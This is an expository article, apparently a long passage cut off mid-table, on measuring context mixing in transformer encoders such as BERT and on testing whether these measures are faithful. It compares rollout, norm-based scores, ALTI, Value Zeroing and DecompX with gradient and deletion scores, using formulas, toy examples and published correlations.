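# Testing context-mixing measures in transformers against gradient saliency and input deletion

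## What do context-mixing measures measure, and what does it mean for them to be faithful?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes these vectors, and a token's new vector can include information from other tokens. This is called context mixing, and it is why the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. A context-mixing measure scores, for every pair of tokens, how much one contributed to the other's vector.

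Transformers compute attention weights, which look like such numbers, and much early work interpreted them that way. But attention is only one component of a layer. A residual connection adds each token's old vector, unchanged, to the attention output, normalization steps rescale the sum, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups published measures that accounted for more and more of these components. They worked almost entirely with encoders, which are transformers in which every token can draw on every other. They mainly used BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which is now a historical model. Later work has applied these ideas to image models and to language models that generate text.

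Nearly every new measure came with evidence that it beat the older ones. Nobody had a list of true contributions to check the measures against, so researchers compared them with gradients, the effect of deleting words, and other measures' scores. They also tested them on sentences in which grammar determines which word matters. How much these checks prove depends on what the measures compute and what "faithful" means.

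### Inside one encoder layer

Take a layer that receives the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For each token $i$, attention adds up transformed versions of all the vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$; the weights for a given $i$ are positive and sum to one. Several attention heads do this in parallel (12 in BERT-base, the standard size), and an output matrix merges their results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, observed that everything after the weights is linear. One can therefore fold the value matrix and the output matrix of head $h$ into a single function $f^h$ and write the attention output as a plain sum over tokens:

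$$\text{ATTN}_i = \sum_{j} \sum_{h} \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j), \qquad f^h(x) = (xW_V^h + b_V^h)\,W_O^h .$$

For each $j$ the inner sum is one vector, and it came through token $j$'s position.

The residual connection then adds $x_i$, the token's own old vector. That addition is easy to assign, since it belongs to token $i$'s own share. Layer normalization looks harder. It subtracts from a vector $y$ the mean of its entries, $m(y)$, divides by their standard deviation, $s(y)$, multiplies by learned factors $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$, and the standard deviation depends on the whole sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, got around this by computing $s(y)$ once, from the total, and dividing every part by that same number. The mean gives no trouble, because the mean of a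 sum is the sum of the means. The output of the attention block is then $z_i = \sum_j z_{i \leftarrow j} + \beta$, with one contribution vector per token:

$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = g_y\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j) + \mathbf{1}[i=j]\,x_i\Big), \qquad g_y(v) = \frac{v - m(v)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma .$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is one for the token itself and zero for all others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

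The split is exact, but it takes the attention weights and the divisor $s(y)$ as given, and both depend on the whole sentence. The contribution vector of "not" is the part of the sum that passed through the position of "not", rather than the change that would result from removing the word.

The second half of the layer is a feed-forward network, two linear maps with a non-linear activation function between them, followed by another residual connection and another normalization. The network processes each token's vector separately, so it moves no information between tokens. It still complicates tracking how much each input token contributed to a vector, because applying the activation function to a sum of contributions generally gives a different result from applying it to each contribution and adding the results. Much of the difference between the measures is in how they handle this problem.

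### From a vector to a score

A contribution vector in BERT-base has 768 entries, which must be reduced to one number to give a score. The simplest way is to take the vector's length. In their 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues scored token $j$ by the length of its part of the attention output, $\lVert \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j) \rVert$. They argued that a large attention weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing, and found that BERT does this with the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The 2021 paper uses the length of the full contribution vector, $\lVert z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$, which also accounts for the residual connection and the first normalization.

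GlobEnc, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, designed, continues to the end of the layer. It passes each contribution vector through the second residual connection and the second normalization,

$$\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} \approx \frac{z_{i \leftarrow j} - m(z_{i \leftarrow j})}{s(z_i^+)} \odot \gamma ,$$

and again takes the length. Here $z_i^+$ is the sum of the feed-forward network's output and its input. The approximation sign marks the omission: the feed-forward network's own output drops out, and the network influences the score only through the divisor. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) later extended the norm-based scores to the network itself.

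Is length the right thing to take? Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons for doubt. Length throws away direction, and a few dimensions in these models hold disproportionately large values, which squaring makes larger still. Their measure, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), asks how close each contribution vector lies to the finished output. It uses the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries:

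$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert z_i \rVert_1 - \lVert z_i - z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert z_i \rVert_1 - \lVert z_i - z_{i \leftarrow k} \rVert_1\big)} .$$

The two conversions can give very different results, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. Suppose three tokens have the contribution vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −2), which add up to (4, 0). Their Euclidean lengths are 3, about 2.2 and 2, so a length-based score divides the credit roughly 41, 31 and 28 per cent. ALTI, which uses L1 distance, gives the first token all the credit because the other two vectors are further from the output than the output's own L1 length. The layer's arithmetic is the same in both cases, and whether to count contributions that partly cancel each other is a matter of definition.

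Value Zeroing works by intervention instead. For a pair $i$, $j$, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, set token $j$'s value vectors to zero in every head, run the rest of the layer as usual, and measure how far token $i$'s output vector has turned:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output with $j$'s values gone. The queries and keys, from which the layer computes its attention weights, stay as they were, so the weights do not shift. That is the advantage over removing a token from the layer's input, which would also rearrange everyone else's attention. The residual connection stays intact too. Because the real layer runs to its end, the feed-forward network and both normalizations count in full. In exchange the scores stop being parts of a sum. Two tokens that carry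 the same information may both score near zero, since the loss of either one alone changes little.

### From one layer to the whole model

All of these are scores for a single layer, and from the second layer on the vector at position $j$ is no longer token $j$. It is already a mixture. To get back to the input words one has to chain the layers together, and the standard way of doing so is rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced for raw attention weights. They average the attention matrix $A$ of a layer over its heads and model the residual connection as an identity matrix of equal weight:

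$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1 .$$

If each entry of $\hat{A}$ is the proportion of information that passes from one position to another, then the amount that travels along a path through the layers is the product of the entries on that path. Multiplying the layers' matrices sums these products over all paths between two positions, which gives the total.

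In a toy example, a two-layer model reads two tokens. In the first layer, position 1 keeps 0.6 of itself and takes 0.4 from position 2, while position 2 keeps 0.8 of itself. In the second layer, position 1 keeps 0.8 of itself and takes 0.2 from position 2. Information from token 2 can reach the final vector at position 1 by moving there in the first layer and staying (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), or by staying at position 2 in the first layer and moving in the second (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). Token 2's rollout score at position 1 is the sum of these, 0.48.

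Usually only one row of the finished matrix matters. A BERT-style classifier puts a special classification token, CLS, at the start of the input. The classification head, a small network that produces the prediction, takes only that token's last-layer vector as input. Words affect the prediction only through this vector, so researchers read the CLS row of the last layer as the importance of each input token. In fill-in-the-blank tasks, the prediction comes from the vector at the masked position, so they use that row instead.

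The most obvious weak point in this reading is rollout's half-and-half assumption, which implies a context-mixing ratio of about a half. Kobayashi and colleagues, who defined this ratio in 2021, measured an average of 19 per cent in BERT-base. The ratio is the length of the summed contribution vectors of all other tokens, divided by the total of that length and the length of the token's own contribution vector. Mohebbi and colleagues answer that the residual connection carries a vector that has already absorbed context in earlier layers, so counting it as "the token itself" understates the mixing. That is a fair objection to using the ratio to describe the whole model, but it doesn't justify the fixed half, which is a guess about what a single layer does. GlobEnc and ALTI avoid the guess by multiplying their own matrices, which already contain the residual connection, and Mohebbi and colleagues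 also use rollout to carry Value Zeroing scores across layers.

Plain rollout can describe a working model badly. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) computes the rollout matrix of DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image transformer, and reports a coefficient of 0.0022, where zero would mean that all rows are equal. The row for one token can therefore be almost identical to the row for any other. Taken literally, this would give every patch of the image nearly the same representation, but the model's patch features are distinct enough to segment images and estimate depth. Rollout leaves out value projections, feed-forward networks, normalization and the true strength of the residual connection, and the discrepancy must come from these omissions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the matrix only as an approximate summary of propagation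 through attention. Abnar and Zuidema had asked for the same caution in 2020.

Rollout also loses information that better single-layer matrices cannot restore. It needs one number per pair of tokens, so it reduces each contribution vector to a scalar before the next layer has acted on it. A long vector that the next layer discards therefore counts as much as an equally long one that it passes on. The product of the matrices also stops at the last layer, before the classification head. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for image classifiers, this makes the CLS row the same whichever class the head predicts.

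DecompX, from Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, drops rollout and keeps the vectors. It writes every representation in every layer as a sum over the input tokens, $x_i^\ell = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^\ell$, and sends each part through the next layer. In the attention step the part that belongs to input token $k$ becomes

$$z_{i \leftarrow k}^\ell = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, x_{j \leftarrow k}^\ell\, W^h ,$$

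with $W^h$ standing for the merged value and output matrices. Learned constants (biases) belong to no token, so the method divides them among the parts according to how strongly each part aligns with them. For the activation function $f$ it draws a straight line through the origin and the point where the total $\zeta$ actually landed, with slope $f(\zeta)/\zeta$, and applies that slope to every part. The parts then still add up to the true output. The same procedure goes on through the classification head, and the result is a signed score per token and class, $y_c = \sum_k y_{c \leftarrow k}$, which sums to the model's raw score (logit) for that class. *DePass* (2025) performs a similar token-by-token decomposition in generative language models, with shares that again sum to the logit.

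It is useful for the contributions to add up correctly, but more than one division of the credit can do so. Suppose one token pushes a unit up by 2 and another pushes it down by 3, and the unit uses ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. The total is −1, so the output and the slope are both zero and neither token receives credit, although the second token switched the unit off. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that a separate slope for each part might capture more, but defend using a common slope as simple and effective.

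The measures cover the following components.

| Measure | Attention | Residual connections | Normalizations | Feed-forward network | Classification head | Across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | weights only | first, fixed at one half | none | no | no | matrix product |
| Norm-based score, 2020 | weights and values | none | none | no | no | single layer |
| Norm-based score, 2021 | weights and values | first | first | no | no | single layer |
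| GlobEnc | weights and values | both | both | only through the divisor | no | rollout |
| ALTI | weights and values | first | first | no | no | rollout |
| Value Zeroing | weights and values | both, left intact | both | yes | no | rollout |
| DecompX | weights and values | both | both | yes, with a straight-line approximation | yes | vectors carried through |

Coverage is a property of the formula, and the ALTI example shows that two formulas can cover the same components and still assign different contributions to the same tokens. The table therefore doesn't rank the measures by faithfulness, although their designers mostly argued that covering more components makes a score more faithful.

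### Faithful, and to what?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. In Abnar and Zuidema's test task, for example, a model given "the key to the cabinets" must predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. A measure that puts its weight on "key" is plausible because "key" grammatically determines the verb's number. If the model answered "singular" because of a general preference for singular verbs, the same scores would still be plausible but would be unfaithful.

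Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme example: a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. It would help people make better decisions, because the sensible-looking maps accompany the correct answers, even if none of the highlighted words affected the prediction. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality or human labels of the right answer. An explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well, and human labels bias the test toward what the model should have done. This rule makes it harder to validate a measure on sentences with a known cue word.

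Jacovi and Goldberg also found that existing tests rest on three assumptions. The first is that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs when its decisions are similar. The third is that the parts of an input matter to different degrees and contribute independently of one another. Tests that delete words rely on this third assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse. In a transformer, each attention weight depends on all the tokens in the sentence, so independence is at best approximately true. They expected every method to fail a strict test somewhere, and called for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

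The phrase "the process by which the model reached its prediction" is also ambiguous for context-mixing measures. A score for token $j$'s contribution to token $i$ in layer 5 describes a representation, and it can be correct even if the prediction hardly depends on that representation. *ICE* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which concerns whether the highlighted tokens are associated with changes in the prediction, from mechanistic faithfulness, which would require examining the internal representations. Most published tests are behavioural, although the measures, at least up to DecompX, describe internal mechanisms.

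Recent definitions of faithfulness name the interventions involved. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered the kind of altered input those interventions produce. Unlike the older wording, this definition can be checked. It also makes faithfulness relative to the intervention, so a measure can be faithful for masking words but unfaithful for swapping them.

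### The usual recipe, and why it needs a stand-in

Nearly everyone who validates a measure computes its scores for a few hundred or a few thousand sentences and compares them with reference scores for the same tokens. The reference is usually gradient×input, which comes from the model's sensitivity to small changes in a token's embedding, or the blank-out score, which is the fall in the predicted probability when a neutral token replaces the original. The comparison usually uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both scores put the tokens in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In a common variant, researchers delete tokens in the order of their scores and measure how the prediction changes, instead of using a reference score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, presents the general scheme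 as a loop of scoring, altering the input and comparing the observed change with the expected one, and notes that its versions are not equivalent.

Context-mixing scores can't be checked against true contributions because even in an open model, where every weight and intermediate vector is available, these numbers don't determine how to divide credit among the tokens. If a model answers "negative" only because "not" and "good" occur together, neither word produces the answer alone. Giving each word half the credit, or giving all of it to "not" or all of it to "good", is a convention that someone has to choose. Such joint effects occur throughout layers full of non-linear functions. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people can't supply the correct labels either, since anyone who could tell whether an interpretation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation.

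Mohebbi and colleagues said in 2023 that their evaluations could not be definitive because there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about evaluating explanations, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A low correlation between a measure and its reference score can therefore mean that the measure is wrong, that the reference is wrong, or that the two estimate different quantities.

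## Should contribution sizes, gradients and deletion effects agree in the first place?

Algebra can show when two scores estimate different quantities. The length of a contribution vector is a property of a representation. A gradient describes how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, and a blank-out score records how it did respond to a large one. In some models these quantities coincide, or at least rank the tokens in the same order, so a low correlation is evidence against a measure. In other models, a correct measure can still correlate badly with its reference score.

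### The formulas

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, the vector that enters the first layer, with entries $e_{ik}$. Let $f$ be the output of interest, usually a logit. The signed form of gradient×input is

$$G_i = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}\, e_{ik} .$$

It is the rate at which the output changes when one starts to scale the whole embedding up or down.

Work on context mixing often uses an unsigned form. Modarressi and colleagues multiply entry by entry in the same way but then take the L2 norm, with $f$ as the logit of the true class:

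$$N_i = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \odot e_i \Big\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}\, e_{ik}\Big)^2} .$$

Ferrando and colleagues use this norm too, alongside a version that averages the absolute values of the products. Neither version can be negative.

The blank-out score compares two runs of the model,

$$B_i = p(y \mid e) - p(y \mid e^{\,i \to u}) ,$$

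where $u$ is the neutral token that replaces token $i$. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, $u$ is BERT's token for unknown words. The model there has to choose between a right and a wrong word form, such as "has" and "have", and $p$ is a softmax over those two logits only.

Removal with attention held fixed keeps the attention weights $\alpha$ from the original run and sets the value vectors of token $j$ to zero:

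$$R_j = f(\alpha, v) - f(\alpha, v^{\neg j}) .$$

This is Value Zeroing's intervention, but the score is a signed change in the output instead of a cosine distance.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second contributes \$10,000. Gradient×input gives these contributions and ranks the first investment higher, while the plain gradient ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct, because the plain gradient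 measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

Removal scores also differ from one another. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by how each removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures and how it summarizes the result. The blank-out score swaps in a neutral token, measures the probability of the right answer and removes one token at a time. Changing any one of these choices gives a different reference score.

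### Three tokens in a linear model

Suppose three tokens have the contribution vectors A = (3, 0.5), B = (0, 2) and C = (0, −1), which sum to (3, 1.5). The readout, a linear classification head, takes the dot product of this sum with $w = (0, 1)$, so it uses only the second coordinate and outputs 1.5.

| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the contribution vector | 3.04 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
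| ALTI share | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Cosine distance after removal | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.03 | A, B, C |
| Signed gradient×input | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | B, A, C |
| Fall in the output after removal | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | B, A, C |
| Gradient×input, L2 norm | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A |

Signed gradient×input and removal agree exactly, for a simple reason. With the attention weights and the normalization divisor fixed, and biases aside, each contribution vector is a matrix times the token's embedding, $c_i = M_i e_i$. The output is then $\sum_i w \cdot M_i e_i$. Its gradient with respect to $e_i$ is $M_i^\top w$, and multiplying that by $e_i$ and summing gives $w \cdot c_i$, which is the very term that vanishes when one removes the token. (The L2 row of the table treats the contribution vectors themselves as the inputs, since the norm depends on that choice.)

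Length ranks A first because A is large in the first coordinate, which the readout ignores. ALTI and the cosine distance, which is Value Zeroing's formula without the rest of the layer, do the same. The cosine row comes from an intervention, like the removal row, but it orders the tokens as length does. The top three rows differ from the others in that they don't use $w$.

Length can still be a good measure of context mixing. With the readout (1, 0), the effects on the output would be 3, 0 and 0, and A would deserve its first place. Each attention head in the next layer also applies its own matrices to a middle-layer vector, so a score for the vector as a whole can't favour one of these uses. But checking such a score against an effect on one output requires a further assumption about directions. The effect is $w \cdot c_i = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert c_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$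 is the angle between the contribution vector and the readout. If $|\cos\theta_i|$ is the same for every token, length and the size of the effect rank the tokens in the same order, but there is no general reason to expect $|\cos\theta_i|$ to be constant.

The choice of gradient formula matters as much as the choice of measure. In the example, the Spearman correlation with length is 0.5 for signed gradient×input and −0.5 for the L2 form, even though the model and the measure are the same. Three tokens are far too few for a real evaluation.

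### What the norm hides

Suppose the gradient for a token is (1, 1) and its embedding is (2, −2). The elementwise products are 2 and −2, which sum to zero, and in a linear model removing the token would change nothing. But the L2 norm of the products is 2.83, so the token looks somewhat important by the unsigned score. Averaging the absolute values gives 2, which also hides the cancellation. An embedding with hundreds of entries can easily have products of opposite sign.

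The L2 form also depends on the coordinate system. If we rotate the axes of this two-dimensional space by 45 degrees and adjust the model's weights to match, the model computes the same function. But the gradient becomes (1.41, 0) and the embedding (0, −2.83), so both products are zero and the norm drops from 2.83 to 0. The signed sum is a dot product, so it stays at zero under any rotation.

An unsigned reference can still be justified, because most context-mixing scores are never negative and so cannot rank a token that lowers the output below one that has no effect. In the table, the signed order places C last although its effect is twice as large as A's. A fairer comparison would use $|G_i|$, the absolute value of the signed sum, which drops the sign only after the entries have cancelled. In a linear model, $|G_i|$ equals the size of the removal effect.

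### What softmax does to an absence

The linear example kept the attention weights fixed. Deleting a token from the input also removes it from the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights that sum to one, so the weights of the remaining tokens increase. If an attention head gives two tokens weights of 0.5 each and both have the value 1, its output is 1. Setting one value to zero with the weights fixed lowers the output by 0.5, but deleting that token gives the other a weight of 1, so the output stays at 1.

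*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove that a transformer without positional embeddings (the vectors that encode word order) cannot represent an additive model, whatever its number of layers, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. An additive model assigns each token a weight and sums the weights, so if "perfect" has a positive weight, five repetitions must score higher than one. In the transformer, the repeated tokens have identical value vectors, and their weighted average is that same vector, so five copies give the same output as one.

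Real models have positional embeddings, so Leemann and colleagues also trained unmodified transformers on artificial texts from a ten-word vocabulary, with labels drawn from an additive rule. When they fed the trained models longer and longer repetitions of "perfect", the outputs hardly changed, and adding layers did not help. Small fully connected networks learned the rule reasonably well. The theorem concerns all texts at once, whereas a set of token scores describes a single sentence, and a transformer might be close to additive near that sentence. However, softmax redistributes weight in single sentences too.

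For one head with weights $\alpha_j$, single-number values $v_j$ and output $F = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, a little algebra gives the effect of each operation on token $i$:

$$\text{zeroing its value:}\quad \alpha_i v_i$$

$$\text{deleting it:}\quad \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(v_i - F)$$

$$\text{gradient×input:}\quad \alpha_i v_i + \alpha_i s_i\,(v_i - F)$$

Here $s_i$ is the token's raw attention score. The last line assumes that the score and value are both proportional to the embedding, and that the head is computing the output of another position, whose query stays the same.

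Zeroing compares a token's value with zero, while deletion compares it with the head's current average, so the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the two tokens have values 1 and 3, again with equal weights, so that the output is 2. Zeroing the first token lowers the output to 1.5, so the token looks helpful, but deleting it raises the output to 3, so it looks harmful. Zeroing and deletion give the same number only if the other tokens' weighted values add up to zero.

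Gradient×input matches neither of them in general, because ordinary gradients also pass through the softmax. For that same first token, gradient×input is 0.5 when both raw scores are 0 and −0.5 when both are 2, although the attention weights are one half each in both cases. In the earlier example, with two values of 1, the extra term from the softmax is zero, so gradient×input matches zeroing.

A blank-out score adds another unknown because it depends on how the model treats the neutral token, which has its own score in the softmax and its own value. In the earlier example with two tokens of value 1, suppose one is replaced with a neutral token of value 0. If the neutral token also receives a weight of 0.5, the output falls by 0.5, as it does with zeroing. If it receives a weight of 0.1, the output falls by only 0.1, which is close to the result of deletion.

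Contribution vectors measure how much a position contributed given the model's attention weights, so the natural comparison is to zero that position while holding the weights fixed. Testing whether the model would have answered differently without a word also requires letting attention redistribute across the remaining words, which fixed weights prevent.

Leemann and colleagues conclude that one number per token is too few. Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and approximates the model's log odds (the difference between the two class logits) as

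$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i(t)\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i(t) = \frac{\exp s(t_i)}{\sum_j \exp s(t_j)} .$$

In one film review, "the" has a positive value and very low importance, so it would push toward a positive verdict on its own but other words easily outweigh it. The researchers then removed up to ten random tokens from a sentence and used each method to predict the new output. SLALOM's error was up to 70 per cent lower than the next-best method's. They had designed one way of fitting SLALOM specifically for this task, which may explain part of the margin. The result is still consistent with the algebra, in which the effect of deleting a token depends on both its value and how much attention it draws.

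### When the scores must agree

The link between gradients and removal doesn't depend on the architecture. Ancona and colleagues write the effect of setting one input $x_i$ to zero as an integral:

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x_i \to t x_i}\, dt .$$

The effect of removing an input is thus the input times the average slope between zero and its actual value. Gradient×input uses the slope at the actual value, so the two agree exactly when that slope equals the average. They disagree badly when the output has levelled off. If $f = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$, the slope at the input is zero, so gradient×input is zero, but removing the input lowers the output by 1.

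A model can meet this condition without being linear. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ with the inputs 2 and 3. The function is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so gradient×input and removal both give each input a score of 6. The scores add up to 12, but removing both inputs lowers the output by only 6. Two methods can therefore agree exactly on each token and still give the wrong combined effect for a pair.

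Ancona and colleagues define a stricter requirement for groups of inputs, called Sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies it if, for every group of $n$ inputs, their scores sum to the change in the output when all $n$ are removed together. They proved that gradient×input, single removal and three other methods satisfy this for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and that all five then give identical scores. Their experiments did not include transformers. The methods agreed in a very shallow network that classified film reviews, but in Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of an effect wrong.

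Single removal also gives a misleading result for the model that responds only to "not" and "good" together. Removing either word eliminates the whole effect, so each gets full credit. Adding either word to an empty input has no effect, so this test gives neither word any credit. (With redundant words the results are reversed.) Covert and colleagues point out that both procedures ignore interactions because each tests only one combination of features per token. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a feature's effect over all combinations and would give each word half the credit, but it needs far more runs of the model.

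The two scores must also refer to the same output. Gradient×input usually starts from the logit of the true class, whereas a blank-out score uses a probability. In a linear model, a token that adds 2 to the logits of both the right and the wrong answer has a gradient×input of 2, but removing it leaves the probability unchanged. Probabilities also compress large differences. Removing a token that adds 2 to the right answer's lead lowers that answer's probability by about 0.016 if the lead is 6 logits, and by 0.46 if it is 1. With two possible answers, this compression cannot change the order of tokens within a sentence, but it gives some sentences far more influence on the average fall in probability.

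For signed gradient×input and removal to give the same numbers, then, it is enough that:

- both refer to the same output,
- removal sets to zero the vector that multiplies the gradient (if a neutral token with embedding $u$ takes the token's place, the matching gradient score multiplies by $e_i - u$ instead of $e_i$),
- the output changes along a straight line as that vector shrinks, including any change in the attention weights.

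A length-based measure needs the assumption about angles as well, and an unsigned reference.

DecompX comes closest of the context-mixing measures to meeting these conditions, because its signed scores sum to a logit. Ancona and colleagues show that layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method, is equivalent to gradient×input with the activation function's derivative replaced by the ratio $f(\zeta)/\zeta$, which DecompX also uses as its slope. For ReLU the ratio and the derivative are equal, so if the attention weights and normalization divisors of a ReLU transformer were frozen, DecompX would reproduce signed gradient×input, apart from its treatment of biases. BERT instead uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for which the two differ (at an input of 1, the ratio is 0.84 and the derivative is 1.08). Its real gradients also pass through the attention weights and the divisors.

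BERT therefore does not meet the conditions exactly. How closely it meets them on ordinary sentences is an empirical question, and the algebra does not determine how high a correlation a correct measure should reach.

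## How well do the measures correlate with gradients and with deleting one token?

Published correlations between context-mixing measures and these two reference scores range from about −0.6 to above 0.8. Most come from three studies of encoders, published between 2020 and 2023, each of which favoured the measure it introduced. The results are hard to reconcile. For example, GlobEnc's correlation with gradient×input on film reviews was 0.77 in 2022, but its correlation with blank-out scores in 2023 was −0.01, about the same as for random numbers.

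### Rollout on a verb-number task

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder from scratch to predict a verb's number from the words before it. The model had six layers, eight heads and vectors of 128 entries, and its accuracy was 96 per cent. For 2,000 test sentences, they correlated the CLS row of each attention matrix with both blank-out scores and input gradients.

Besides raw attention and rollout, the tests included attention flow, another way of combining attention weights across layers. It treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from an input token to a later vector. The smallest weight on a path limits how much that path can carry, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights along it.

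| Score | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout correlates much more strongly than raw attention with blank-out, and slightly more strongly with gradients. These correlations are averages over sentences, and they vary a lot from one sentence to another. For blank-out, the standard deviation is 0.24 with rollout and 0.39 with raw attention.

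For this model, raw attention in the first layer ranks the words almost as well as rollout in the last, with correlations of 0.69 against 0.71 on blank-out and 0.53 against 0.54 on gradients. One would expect this before any mixing has taken place. In the middle layers, raw attention's correlations drop to about zero, so rollout's advantage depends on which layer of raw attention one compares it with.

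Rollout starts at only 0.32 because of how it scores CLS itself. In the first layer, the CLS row of the rollout matrix differs from raw attention only because the residual connection adds one half to CLS's own entry. All the other tokens stay in the same order. The correlation could therefore fall from 0.69 to 0.32 only if CLS was among the ranked tokens and moved up to a place where the blank-out scores did not put it. Moving a single token can have an effect this large. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, moving the last token of a perfect ranking to the top lowers Spearman's correlation by $6/(n+1)$, so with 15 tokens it falls from 1 to 0.625.

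Abnar and Zuidema also looked at a sentence that the model got wrong. Rollout and attention flow both gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, and replacing that noun with a singular one flipped the model's answer. A measure that only matched grammar would not have given that noun a high score. However, this is a single example that the researchers chose.

Rollout's fairly good results on a small model trained for a single grammatical task did not carry over to a pre-trained model. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled positive or negative), rollout's last-layer correlation with gradients averaged only 0.13 over 100 sentences, compared with 0.14 for attention flow and 0.09 for raw attention. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02, and the gap between rollout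 and raw attention is too small to draw conclusions from.

### GlobEnc and the size of the residual

In their 2022 GlobEnc paper, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and HateXplain (hate speech detection). For every validation sentence, they chained each measure's matrices by rollout, took the CLS row of the last layer and correlated it with the unsigned L2 form of gradient×input.

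Their comparison works as an ablation, because it changes one ingredient of the measure at a time.

| Measure, chained by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, residual fixed at one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
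| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

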